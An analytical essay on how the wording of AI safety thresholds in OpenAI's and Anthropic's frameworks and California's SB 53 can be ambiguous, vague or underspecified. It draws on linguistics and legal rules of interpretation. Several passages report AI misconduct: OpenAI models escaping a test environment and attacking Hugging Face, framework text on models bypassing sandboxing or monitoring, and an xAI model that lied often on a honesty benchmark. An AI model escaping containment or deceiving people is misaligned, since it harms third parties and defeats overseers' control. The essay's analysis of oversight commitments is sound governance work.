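# Vagueness, ambiguity and underspecification in AI safety thresholds

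## What a safety threshold says, and three ways its wording can fail to decide a case

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish frontier safety frameworks, documents in which they promise to act if a model becomes able to help someone cause a catastrophe. Anthropic (2023) released the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year and has revised it often since, with version 3.3 taking effect in May 2026. Some recent laws place similar conditions on developers.

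The core of a framework is its safety thresholds. A safety threshold is a stated condition (a capability, a risk or a level of harm) that triggers a duty once a model meets it. The duty may be to add safeguards before release, to protect the model better against theft, or to stop developing it.

All of this assumes that people can tell whether a model has met the condition. Often they cannot, usually because nobody has run the right test or because the tests disagree. But sometimes people have the test results and still cannot decide, because of how the condition is worded. The wording is ambiguous if it has two distinct readings, vague if its terms have borderline cases, and underspecified if it leaves out something the verdict depends on, such as which tools a person would have used without the model.

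### The parts of a threshold

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (an AI system's ability to speed up AI research). If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

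A model crosses OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means measured against what would have happened without the model. The definition has an actor (novices), a capability (help in creating known threats), a comparison (the tools of 2021) and a degree ("meaningful"). OpenAI sets out alongside it the harm it fears and the duty that follows when a model crosses the threshold.

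Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. The baseline is the set of tools and knowledge against which an evaluator measures uplift.

Three of OpenAI's High thresholds divide up as follows, with the framework's own words in quotation marks.

| Part | Biological and chemical | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | "Novice" actors: anyone with a basic relevant technical background | None named | Every OpenAI researcher |
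| Capability | Help in creating known threats | Scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets | The work of a mid-career research engineer acting as an assistant |
| Comparison | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | "Existing" bottlenecks, with no date | The researchers' own 2024 baseline |
| Degree | "Meaningful" | "Removes" the bottlenecks | Equivalent to a "highly performant" assistant |
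| Harm | More likely and more frequent terror attacks by non-state actors | A shift in the balance between cyber attack and cyber defence | None directly; a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate |
| Duty | High-standard security; safeguards against misuse before external release | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model (one pursuing aims its developers did not intend) for large-scale internal use | High-standard security |

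The harm column gives OpenAI's reason for drawing the line where it did. An evaluator does not have to find that anyone has been harmed, or even that harm is likely. A footnote defines "severe harm" as the death or "grave injury" of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

Drafters can word one part of a threshold well and another badly. The biological threshold ties the comparison to a year but describes the degree only as "meaningful". The cybersecurity threshold doesn't name an actor. That may be a gap, or OpenAI may not care who the actor is, in which case the sentence is complete. Telling these two situations apart requires some terms from linguistics and philosophy.

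### Ambiguity, and how linguists test for it

In everyday speech "ambiguous" means little more than "unclear", and developers use it that way too. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and said that its new policy clarified the "ambiguous definition" of the interval. "Ambiguous" here could mean either that the definition had two readings or that it didn't specify the day on which the interval began.

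Philosophers of language use "ambiguity" more narrowly. Adam Sennet, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011), reserves the word for signs that have more than one legitimate meaning within a language. The ambiguity can come from a single word, such as "bat", which can mean the animal or the piece of sports equipment. It can also come from structure, even when every word is clear. A "superfluous hair remover" may be a device that removes superfluous hair, or a hair remover that nobody needs. Structure is more likely to cause trouble in a long policy sentence, where an "and", an "or" and a trailing qualification can group in several ways. Sennet gives the example "He got drunk and fired or divorced", where a logician would use brackets to show the grouping.

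An ambiguous phrase must have at least two possible understandings, but having two is not enough to make a phrase ambiguous. The linguists Zwicky and Sadock give the example "My sister is the Ruritanian Secretary of State" in their 1975 paper *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them*. The sister may be older or younger than the speaker, may have the post by birth or by merit, and may be left-handed. The sentence still has only one meaning, which leaves those details open. "They saw her duck", by contrast, has two meanings, one about a bird and one about a movement.

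A further test is to affirm and deny the same word in one sentence. "That bank isn't a bank" sounds odd but can be true of a riverside, because "bank" has two meanings. "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" cannot be true of anyone, so "aunt" has a single meaning that covers both a mother's sister and a father's sister.

Another test counts the combinations of events a sentence can describe. "Morton tossed down his lunch" can mean that he bolted it or that he threw it to the ground. The test adds a second man, as in "Morton and Oliver tossed down their lunches." If the verb had a single loose meaning, four combinations would fit, including the one where Morton eats and Oliver throws. Speakers accept only the two in which both men do the same thing, and they hear the crossed combinations as a joke. Zwicky and Sadock take the missing combinations as evidence of ambiguity. The sentence about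 the sister gives a different result. If it says she is both the Ruritanian Secretary of State and a prominent composer, she may have held one distinction for years and acquired the other last week, and speakers don't hear that as a joke.

### Vagueness

A term is vague when it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even for someone who knows all the relevant facts. The usual example is "bald". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the case of a man 1.8 metres in height, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Measuring him more accurately would not settle whether he is tall, because his height is already known.

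Kennedy's *Ambiguity and Vagueness* describes ambiguity as uncertainty about which of several underlying structures the words stand for, and vagueness as uncertainty about the actual meaning of a particular term.

An author can clear up an ambiguity without departing from ordinary usage, but she can't clear up vagueness that way. Someone who says "child" can explain that she meant an immature human being and not somebody's offspring, because the word has both meanings. She can't explain in the same way that she meant anyone under eighteen because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on vagueness points out, the word has no such meaning. She can announce that she will use it that way from now on, but then she is making a new rule.

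According to the same entry, people should react differently to learning of each fault. Suppose an evaluator declares that a model crossed a threshold, then learns that a key word has a second sense. She can stand by her statement and add which sense she meant. If she learns instead that the model is a borderline case, she has lost her grounds for the statement and should withdraw or hedge it.

### Underspecification, generality and context

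A threshold is underspecified if it leaves out a condition on which the verdict depends. Machine-learning researchers use the term differently, and many linguists apply it to words like "aunt" that leave a detail open. The narrower sense is more useful for thresholds, because most of the details they leave open do not affect the verdict.

Philosophers' stock examples "Steel is strong enough" and "Tipper is ready" don't specify what the steel is strong enough for or what Tipper is ready for. Some philosophers hold that such a sentence does not yet express anything that could be true or false. *What is Said?*, by Schoubye and Stokke, argues that the question under discussion in a conversation enriches what the sentence conveys, and that sentences like these only look incomplete. On either view, a reader still needs to get the purpose from somewhere. Two engineers talking about a bridge share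 a question that supplies it. The readers of a published framework, who include its drafters, outside evaluators and regulators, may have quite different questions in mind.

Generality resembles underspecification but is harmless. "Aunt" doesn't specify the side of the family, but the word applies to an aunt on either side. Wording is underspecified, rather than merely general, if filling in the missing detail in different ways changes the verdict. OpenAI's biological threshold doesn't specify the novice's nationality, but no verdict depends on it. Had OpenAI left out the year 2021, a model might have crossed the threshold when compared with the tools of that year but not when compared with the AI systems already on the market.

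Context-sensitivity is different again, because a context-sensitive word has one meaning but applies to different things in different contexts. "I" refers to whoever is speaking, and "tall" can mean tall for a philosopher or tall for a jockey. Frameworks use such words too. Which tools count as "existing", for example, depends on the date, so a threshold containing that word may become harder to cross each year as tools improve, even if nobody edits it. Context-sensitivity isn't a problem if the surrounding text or the shared situation fixes the value, but if neither does, the sentence is underspecified. One of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability is that the outcome be out of reach of "existing tools and resources". The framework adds a year in brackets, again 2021, but only as an example, after an "e.g."

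### One sentence with all three faults

Suppose a developer's duty to withhold a model depends on whether this sentence is true: "The model gives novices significant uplift in causing severe harm." The sentence is invented, but a safety framework might contain something like it.

The word "significant" is ambiguous. In statistics, a significant difference is one that chance alone would rarely produce, but in ordinary use it is one large enough to matter. A difference can be significant in either sense without being significant in the other. A trial with ten thousand people could reliably detect a rise in success from 2% to 3%, which few would call large, while a trial with ten people could easily miss a rise of thirty percentage points. The contradiction test confirms the ambiguity, because "The uplift was significant, but it wasn't significant" would be a clumsy but consistent report of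 the larger trial.

The word "novices" creates a second ambiguity, between what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls collective and distributive readings. "The politicians lifted the piano" can mean that they lifted it together or that each lifted it in turn. Likewise, the threshold may concern what novices gain as a group or what each novice gains. Suppose that 100,000 novices attempt an attack, and that the model raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 11 in 100,000. Each novice's chance has risen by only a hundredth of a percentage point, but the expected number of successful attacks has risen from one to eleven.

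Next, the gaps. Uplift is a difference between two quantities, and in the simplest case an evaluator can write it as

uplift = (chance of success with the model) − (chance of success with the baseline).

The invented sentence gives no baseline, so the second term is missing. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that a novice succeeds 12% of the time with the new model. The same novice would succeed 2% of the time with textbooks, 9% with textbooks and a search engine, and 11% with a model that was already publicly available last year. The uplift is then ten points, three points or one point, and the word "uplift" doesn't specify which baseline to use. The sentence also doesn't specify a scale. Going from 2% to 12% is a gain of ten points or a sixfold increase, and the two scales can differ much more for very rare events. A rise from one in a million to ten in a million is tenfold, but only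 0.0009 percentage points. The sentence also omits how long the novice has and whether the model's safeguards are switched on during the test.

Suppose that the drafters now repair everything mentioned so far. "Significant" means large. The sentence concerns a single novice with a month to work, the baseline is a search engine, the safeguards are off, and the scale is percentage points. A gain of a tenth of a point is clearly not large. A gain of sixty points clearly is. What about eight? Here there may be no answer to find. One could draw a line at eight points or at nine, and each would be a precisification, a way of making a vague term sharp that respects its clear cases, but the word favours neither. (The old sorites argument starts from here: if a tenth of a point never turns a small gain into a large one, it seems that no gain is ever large.)

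The other terms have borderline cases too. It is unclear whether a retired nurse or a second-year biology student is a novice in microbiology. OpenAI's explanation, "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", is an improvement, but "basic" and "relevant" are also vague. Its footnote on severe harm has the same problem, because "thousands" and "grave injury" are vague. Ten thousand deaths clearly fall under "thousands" and two hundred clearly do not, but an evaluator could hesitate over fifteen hundred.

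The word "harm" is merely general, since it covers both a released pathogen and a disabled power grid. If either would be severe enough, the sentence applies to both, and nobody needs to amend it.

### Four diagnostic questions

Faced with an actual threshold that people disagree about, one can find the fault by asking four things.

1. Can someone list the readings and paraphrase each one separately?
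2. Does a question such as "compared with what?" have an answer that the text omits?
3. Do borderline cases remain for someone who knows every fact?
4. Would more data alone settle the matter?

When it is unclear whether a model meets a threshold, it saves effort to ask first whether more data would settle it. The wording is at fault if two careful people could know every fact about the model, including how it would perform in any trial, with any user, under any conditions, and still disagree. If those facts would settle the question, the wording is fine and the evaluators lack evidence.

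The imaginary file matters because many cases look borderline only because of the method used to check them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on vagueness calls these relative borderline cases. For example, a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index. If that doesn't settle the question, she can try a weight-for-height chart, which also has limits. The boy is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method of inquiry could settle whether he is obese. Until that is established, it makes sense to look for a better method.

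In real disputes, the full facts are not available, and it can be hard to tell whether they would settle the question. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its thresholds for AI research and development. It added that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming increasingly difficult and rested on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Better tests might have made the assessments less subjective. Or the threshold might be vague, so that experts who agreed about every test result would still have differed over whether the model's abilities amount to what the threshold describes. Anthropic's remark is compatible with both possibilities.

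One way to find ambiguity is to write down the possible readings. Anthropic did so in April 2026, after readers pointed out a problem in version 3.0 of its policy. One threshold concerned AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This might mean doubling the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve, or doubling the productivity of researchers. If researchers worked twice as fast but had the same number of chips, capabilities might improve at much less than twice the rate. Version 3.1 states that Anthropic means the rate of progress in capabilities. There were only two readings, each could be paraphrased separately, and the drafters could say which one they had intended all along.

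One can test a threshold for underspecification by checking whether it specifies the baseline for comparison, the period, the people concerned and the safeguards in place. A missing detail is a fault only if different ways of filling it in would change the verdict. Unlike the two readings of "significant", these possibilities can't all be listed, because one can always think of another baseline. Dictionary definitions don't help in choosing among them.

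The question about borderline cases is best asked last, because almost any case will feel borderline while a comparison is missing. Supplying the comparison makes some of these cases clear, but not all. Another example from the entry on vagueness, "tall for an eighteenth-century French man", fixes the comparison exactly, yet some eighteenth-century Frenchmen were still neither clearly tall nor clearly not.

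Someone who sees vagueness too readily risks giving up on a question that has an answer. For example, a snake's tail begins where its rib cage ends, though people pose the question as a riddle because they assume it has no answer. An evaluator who is quick to call a hard case borderline may likewise have missed a fact that would decide it.

### Where the tests give unclear results

The linguistic tests work well on clear cases and less well on disputed ones. Their best-known weakness appears when one reading implies the other. In English, "dog" can mean any canine or only a male one, so every situation that fits the narrow reading also fits the broad one. Zwicky and Sadock show that the test of counting combinations then fails. "I saw a dog, and so did Harold" seems to allow every mixture of sexes, so "dog" appears to have a single general meaning even if it has two. The contradiction test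 works somewhat better, because "That dog isn't a dog; it's a bitch" can be read without contradiction.

Many phrases in safety thresholds can be read in two ways, one of which implies the other. "Gives novices uplift" could mean that a model helps novices in general or that it helps at least some of them. Helping novices in general implies helping some, so counting combinations will not show whether the phrase has two meanings or one loose meaning. The same difficulty arose in *Smith v. United States*, where the question was whether a penalty for using a firearm in a crime applied to a man who had offered to trade a gun for drugs. Using a gun as a weapon is one way of using it. "Use" could therefore have a narrow and a broad sense here, or a single broad sense that people usually apply to typical cases, and the linguistic tests do not obviously favour either description.

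Context-sensitive words can be mistaken for ambiguous ones. Suppose James wants to meet a man who is tall for a philosopher, and Jane wants to meet a man who is tall for a jockey. "James and Jane want to meet a tall man" then sounds slightly wrong, much as a pun does, but few would say that "tall" has a separate meaning for every occupation. Sennet, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, advises running several tests in controversial cases and treating the results with care. Gillon, in *Ambiguity, generality, and indeterminacy* (1990), also discusses the limitations of the contradiction test, and gives separate tests for vagueness and generality.

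Comparisons are borderline cases between ambiguity and underspecification. "The model helps novices more than experts" can mean that it helps novices more than it helps experts, or that it helps novices more than experts help them. This is a structural ambiguity, because there are exactly two ways to fill in the missing words. The shorter sentence "The model helps novices more" is underspecified, because it can be completed in an unlimited number of ways. Anthropic's threshold about compressing two years of progress could go into either class. Its drafters could list its two readings, but a linguist might reply that "AI progress" has one general meaning and that the text left out how to measure it. The label matters little in that case, because choosing a reading and stating the measure would lead to the same amendment.

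Vagueness is hard to diagnose cleanly because the term "borderline case" is itself vague. Eight points of uplift may be borderline and sixty clearly large, but it is unclear at what figure the borderline cases end. Some philosophers deny that "borderline case" is vague in this way. Whether or not they are right, two evaluators may disagree about whether a model is a borderline case at all.

Claims of ambiguity also call for particular caution. The philosopher Saul Kripke called it "the lazy man's approach" to posit an ambiguity whenever a counterexample threatens a favourite thesis, and anyone who has broken a rule has a similar motive to claim that its words had a second sense. Such claims can be true, but a proposed second reading should pass some independent test. One such claim figures in the dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

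### Several faults in one clause

More than one of the four questions can apply to the same threshold. Most words are both ambiguous and vague, and most are general as well. "Child", for example, is ambiguous because it can mean offspring or immature offspring, vague because the second sense has borderline cases, and general because it covers both girls and boys. In the invented sentence, "significant" has a statistical sense and an everyday sense, and the everyday sense is vague. The sentence also lacks a baseline, and replacing "significant" with a better word would not supply one.

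It therefore helps to identify the fault in a threshold's wording before proposing a change. Anthropic's amendment of April 2026 removed one reading of its threshold, but did not settle whether a year in which capabilities advanced about twice as fast as before would meet it. OpenAI's reference to the tools of 2021 supplies a baseline but leaves "meaningful" vague. Replacing "significant uplift" with "uplift of at least ten percentage points" draws a sharp line, but in the example above the same model gains ten points over textbooks and three over a search engine, so the new wording cannot decide that case until someone names the baseline. And if one party to a dispute takes "significant" to mean statistically detectable while the other takes it to mean large, a bigger trial will measure the uplift more accurately but will not resolve their disagreement over the word.

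## Ambiguity: when a threshold has two distinct readings

Drafters can fix an ambiguous threshold without running any tests if they notice that it has two readings. The ambiguity may come from a single word or from the structure of a sentence or table.

The word "deploy" has two senses in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. It can mean releasing a model to customers, or putting it to any use, including by OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI promises that models at the High level will have safeguards "before they are deployed". Staff could use such a model for months before this promise took effect if "deployed" means released to customers, but not if it includes internal use. OpenAI writes elsewhere of agents "deployed only internally", so it uses the broader sense at least sometimes. In its table of thresholds, it mostly avoids the ambiguity by writing "external deployment" or "large-scale internal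 deployment".

The Critical threshold for cybersecurity is ambiguous in its structure rather than in any single word. One way for a model to cross it is to find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems. (A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.) This could mean that the model must produce exploits of every severity in each of the many systems, or only that its exploits must cover every severity when taken together. A model that finds only minor flaws in most systems and severe ones in a few could meet the threshold on the second reading but not on the first.

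That phrase came into dispute in July 2026, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' safety commitments, thought a plain reading put the models at the Critical level, but allowed that "of all severity levels" might require a more severe class of exploit than the models had used (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). Nolan calls the problem vagueness, though part of it is what "all" applies to. In September, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* paraphrases the threshold without the severity levels.

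### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Another row of the same table had already caused a public dispute in February 2026. On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. According to the accompanying safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI did so as a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level but could not rule it out.

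The framework's table has one column each for the capability, the risk and the safeguards. The row for High cybersecurity capability reads roughly as follows, with the framework's own words in quotation marks.

| Capability threshold | Associated risk of severe harm | Safeguard guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| The model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations | More and larger cyberattacks may upset the balance between attack and defence | High-standard security; safeguards against misuse for external deployment; contributions to cyberdefence |
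| (same threshold) | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models that could bypass sandboxing or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks | High-standard safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" |

OpenAI's table lists the risks in one cell and the safeguards in another cell of the same row, without matching particular risks to particular safeguards. Long-range autonomy is roughly the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a serious cyberattack, without human direction.

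On the strict reading, OpenAI must have misalignment safeguards in place before it uses any model with High cybersecurity capability internally on a large scale. On OpenAI's reading, it needs them only if the model also has long-range autonomy. The two readings lead to different results only when a model with High cybersecurity capability is used internally on a large scale and lacks long-range autonomy. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

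OpenAI wrote in a note in the system card that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The wording could suggest that the safeguards were necessary regardless of the model's autonomy. OpenAI meant that they are needed only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

The choice of reading mattered because, on the strict one, OpenAI would have had difficulty showing that it had kept its promise. It disclosed that it had been monitoring internal use of its models for five months, but asynchronously, so the monitoring could detect harmful behaviour but not prevent it. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which it assesses whether its safeguards are sufficient.

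The Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to do so and thereby violating SB 53, the California law that has required major developers to publish and follow safety frameworks since January 2026. Nolan (2026) reported the accusation on 10 February in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

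Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, denied that the rules were unclear, writing that he had read the relevant documents and "it doesn't look ambiguous to me." Gallagher, writing from the Midas Project's side in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. She adds that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model ships.

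OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied with frontier safety laws, including SB 53. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" on proxy evaluations. The spokesperson said internal experts had confirmed this, including the Safety Advisory Group, the OpenAI leaders who oversee the framework. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

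### Evidence in the text for each reading

The safeguard entry has a condition, "for large-scale internal deployment", and the misuse entry has one too. The drafters could have added one about autonomy but didn't, which is some evidence for the strict reading.

A list elsewhere in OpenAI's framework is better evidence. It includes "Lack of Autonomous Capability", meaning that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously, among the claims OpenAI might make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. So OpenAI would apparently argue a lack of autonomy inside a Safeguards Report, where the Safety Advisory Group could examine the evidence. On OpenAI's reading, a cyber-capable model without long-range autonomy would never need that part of the report. The entry would still be useful for other kinds of model that the list covers, but it would apply to fewer cases.

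Critics can also cite the framework's separate table of Research Categories, which covers capabilities that OpenAI studies but does not yet track with thresholds. In the row on long-range autonomy, OpenAI's response is to "require a 'misalignment' safeguards report" if a model is High or Critical in any tracked area. Read literally, this makes High capability sufficient by itself. But because the sentence appears in a row about autonomy, under the heading "Potential response", OpenAI could say that it presupposes a model capable of long-range autonomy. The row on models that undermine their safeguards refers to a "discovered" capability or propensity, but the autonomy row does not use that word.

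Under the literal reading of that row, OpenAI would also have needed a misalignment report for each of the other recent models it was already treating as High in biology. This could mean that OpenAI had been neglecting its framework for some time, or that the drafters never meant the sentence so broadly.

The way the framework connects safeguards to risks supports OpenAI's reading. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and OpenAI's staff choose safeguards by first identifying how the associated risk could come about, then looking for measures that address it. In the cybersecurity row, the only risk that misalignment safeguards obviously address is the one that begins with long-range autonomy. The other two High rows, on biology and self-improvement, mention no such risk and don't require misalignment safeguards. One would expect this pattern if misalignment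 safeguards are meant to address that risk.

The safeguard entry on its own is not ambiguous. No regrouping of its words produces a condition about autonomy, and to that extent Calvin was right. The row as a whole has two readings, because the risk column might only explain the duty or might also limit it, and the framework has no explicit rule on the point. Anyone can state the two readings separately, so OpenAI's claim passes the minimum test for ambiguity. However, its reading is the weaker one, because a reader has to apply a phrase from a sentence about risk to a separate list of duties.

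### What OpenAI's reading leaves open

OpenAI's clarification removed the ambiguity but made the duty depend on whether a model has long-range autonomy, which OpenAI could not measure well. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it did not have robust evaluations or thresholds for this. It relied on proxy evaluations, such as the benchmark TerminalBench, whose scores serve as indirect evidence.

OpenAI assumed that the model had High cybersecurity capability because it could not rule this out. It did not make the same assumption about autonomy, even though its tests for autonomy were weaker. If it had, both readings of the threshold would have required the safeguards.

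OpenAI could defend the difference on the grounds that the model had met every warning level the company had set in advance for cybersecurity, while the proxy evaluations and internal experts both suggested that it lacked long-range autonomy. Settling what the sentence means did not determine how much weight such evidence deserves.

The issue came up again in July. The models that attacked Hugging Face had reportedly operated on their own for days, and Johnston told Nolan that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI was treating one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity. If that model also had long-range autonomy, both readings required misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, so the choice between them mattered less. People could still disagree about whether running a model in an internal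 test counts as "deployment".

### Whether later documents changed the wording

OpenAI has designated its later *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under California's law. The document's "Tier 2" for cyber offence repeats most of the High threshold from the *Preparedness Framework*. But its table of tiers has only descriptions and examples, with no columns for risks or safeguards, so it omits both the phrase about autonomy and the duty to add misalignment safeguards. Autonomy appears instead under loss of control, in tiers that OpenAI describes as largely exploratory. The new document therefore lacks the disputed row and does not settle how to read it. OpenAI continues to use the *Preparedness Framework* alongside it.

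*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. Two weeks later, OpenAI's announcement about Astra still linked to the page that introduced the April 2025 version, which suggests that the clarification promised in February had not yet appeared.

OpenAI has since adopted one rule that avoids the problem. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. Constantin reports that the company now requires automated monitoring during all reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. As reported, this requirement depends on a model's general capability, with no further condition about autonomy.

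### Two structural ambiguities in SB 53

SB 53 also has structural ambiguities. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to either "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or property damage and losses worth over $1 billion. The sentence continues with "arising from a single incident involving a frontier model doing any of the following", and then lists three kinds of conduct: giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; carrying out cyberattacks or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight; and evading the control of the developer or user.

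It is unclear whether deaths and injuries count together. Suppose that an incident kills 30 people and seriously injures another 25. Counted together they make 55, which is enough. If the law requires more than 50 deaths or more than 50 serious injuries, the incident falls short. With D for the number of people killed and S for the number of survivors with serious injuries, the two readings are:

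- combined: D + S > 50
- separate: D > 50 or S > 50

The readings disagree when deaths and serious injuries each number 50 or fewer but together exceed 50. Both are grammatical because "more than 50 people" completes both "death of" and "serious injury to". A reader can apply it to each phrase separately, or once to a single group of people who are all either killed or seriously injured. The combined reading makes more sense of the law, because on the separate reading an incident that killed 50 people and seriously injured another 50 would not meet the threshold, while one that seriously injured 51 and killed nobody would.

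Short paraphrases can hide the ambiguity. Nolan gives the figure as more than 50 deaths and OpenAI as "greater than 50 fatalities", and neither mentions injuries, though OpenAI presents its figure only as an example of the risks it covers.

It is also unclear whether "arising from a single incident" modifies only the property damage or the deaths and injuries too. Suppose a model helps 60 poisoners who act independently and each kill one person. The 60 deaths count towards the total on the first reading but not on the second, because no single incident killed more than one person.

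The list at the end of the sentence suggests that the incident phrase probably applies to both harms. The list describes what the model does in the "incident", so if the phrase applied only to property damage, the list would too. A foreseeable and material risk of contributing to 51 deaths would then be catastrophic however the deaths came about, even if the model had merely given bad medical advice to many unconnected patients. The legislature is unlikely to have drawn up a list of weapons, crimes and escapes from control just to limit property claims. OpenAI's paraphrase keeps "arising from a single incident" at the end of the sequence but omits the list, so its readers lack the best evidence for what the phrase modifies.

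### Rewriting the clause

To fix an ambiguity, a drafter lists the readings and finds a case where they give different results. She then decides what should happen in that case and rewrites the clause so that only one reading remains. For SB 53, she could write "a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people in total, or causes more than one billion dollars in property damage", and leave the statute's list unchanged. Moving "single incident" to the front makes it apply to both harms, and "in total" makes deaths and injuries count together.

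OpenAI could clarify its safeguard entry by adding either "whether or not the model has long-range autonomy" or "if the model also has long-range autonomy". Either phrase would have prevented the dispute over what the framework required, but only the first would have meant that OpenAI didn't need to measure autonomy.

Drafters have trouble noticing a second reading because they already know what they meant. Readers noticed that Anthropic's threshold about compressing two years of AI progress into one could be read in two ways. A developer could check for ambiguity by asking people who had no part in writing a draft to use it to classify a few invented models. Because the exercise specifies each model's properties, any disagreement probably comes from the draft's wording.

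The choice of reading can also change how much protection a framework gives. OpenAI's reading requires safeguards in fewer cases than the strict one. When a developer publishes such a choice as a clarification, readers need to know which models it exempts, because under the strict reading the edit weakens a commitment.

### Rules for reading a clause that nobody rewrote

Often someone has to apply an ambiguous clause before anyone has rewritten it. Courts have several rules for interpreting such clauses. Under the rule of the last antecedent, a qualifying phrase normally modifies only the item just before it. The US Supreme Court applied this rule in *Barnhart v. Thomas* (2003), in which a former elevator operator sought disability benefits. To qualify, she had to be unable to do her previous work or any other substantial work "which exists in the national economy". She argued that her old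 job had nearly disappeared. The Court held that the qualifying phrase applied only to other work, so it did not matter whether her old job still existed.

Under the series-qualifier rule, by contrast, a phrase that follows a list of parallel items normally modifies all of them. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) the Court considered a law on equipment that could "store or produce" telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator". It applied the generator phrase to both verbs, so the definition excluded systems that stored numbers without using such a generator. The comma before "using" supported that reading.

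The last-antecedent rule and the series-qualifier rule conflict in SB 53. Under the first, "arising from a single incident" modifies only property damage, and the lack of a comma before "arising" gives this reading some support. Under the second, the phrase also modifies deaths and injuries. Both rules are only presumptions, which context and purpose can override. Here, the list in the definition and the law's focus on a few specified kinds of catastrophe both favor applying the phrase to deaths and injuries too.

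Grammar favours the strict reading of OpenAI's table. "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" naturally modifies the rest of its own sentence, and neither grammatical rule would extend it to another column. OpenAI's best argument rests on the purpose of the safeguards, which is to reduce the risks listed beside them. But the framework is also meant to have safeguards ready before a dangerous model is in use, and a condition that nobody can yet measure reliably does not serve that purpose well.

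When other rules fail, a court may read a contract against the party who drafted it. California's Civil Code has a version of this rule, which directs courts to interpret uncertain language against the party who caused the uncertainty. A safety framework is not an ordinary contract, so the rule may have no legal force here, but the reason behind it still applies, because OpenAI wrote the table alone and could have amended it at any time in the almost ten months before it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The rule is of little use for SB 53, because the legislature wrote the definition and neither side in a dispute would be its author.

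### Ambiguity claimed after the fact

A company that writes a rule, applies it and profits from the result has an especially strong motive to find a second reading after the fact that lets it proceed. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, as saying that its earlier version created an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky did not think that this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

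Some late claims have very little support in the text. By Gallagher's account, the developer xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the rule did not apply because the model was designed for coding. If her summary is accurate, xAI was adding an exception rather than choosing between two readings. OpenAI's claim has more support, because the words about autonomy do appear in the relevant row.

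The timing of OpenAI's claim is mixed evidence. OpenAI published its note on the day of the release, five days before Nolan reported the accusation, so the note doesn't look like an improvised reply to critics. But the note appeared only once a model's release depended on OpenAI's reading, and OpenAI cited no earlier case in which it had applied that reading. The introduction to the same system card states that treating the model as High activates "the associated safeguards", and mentions no exception.

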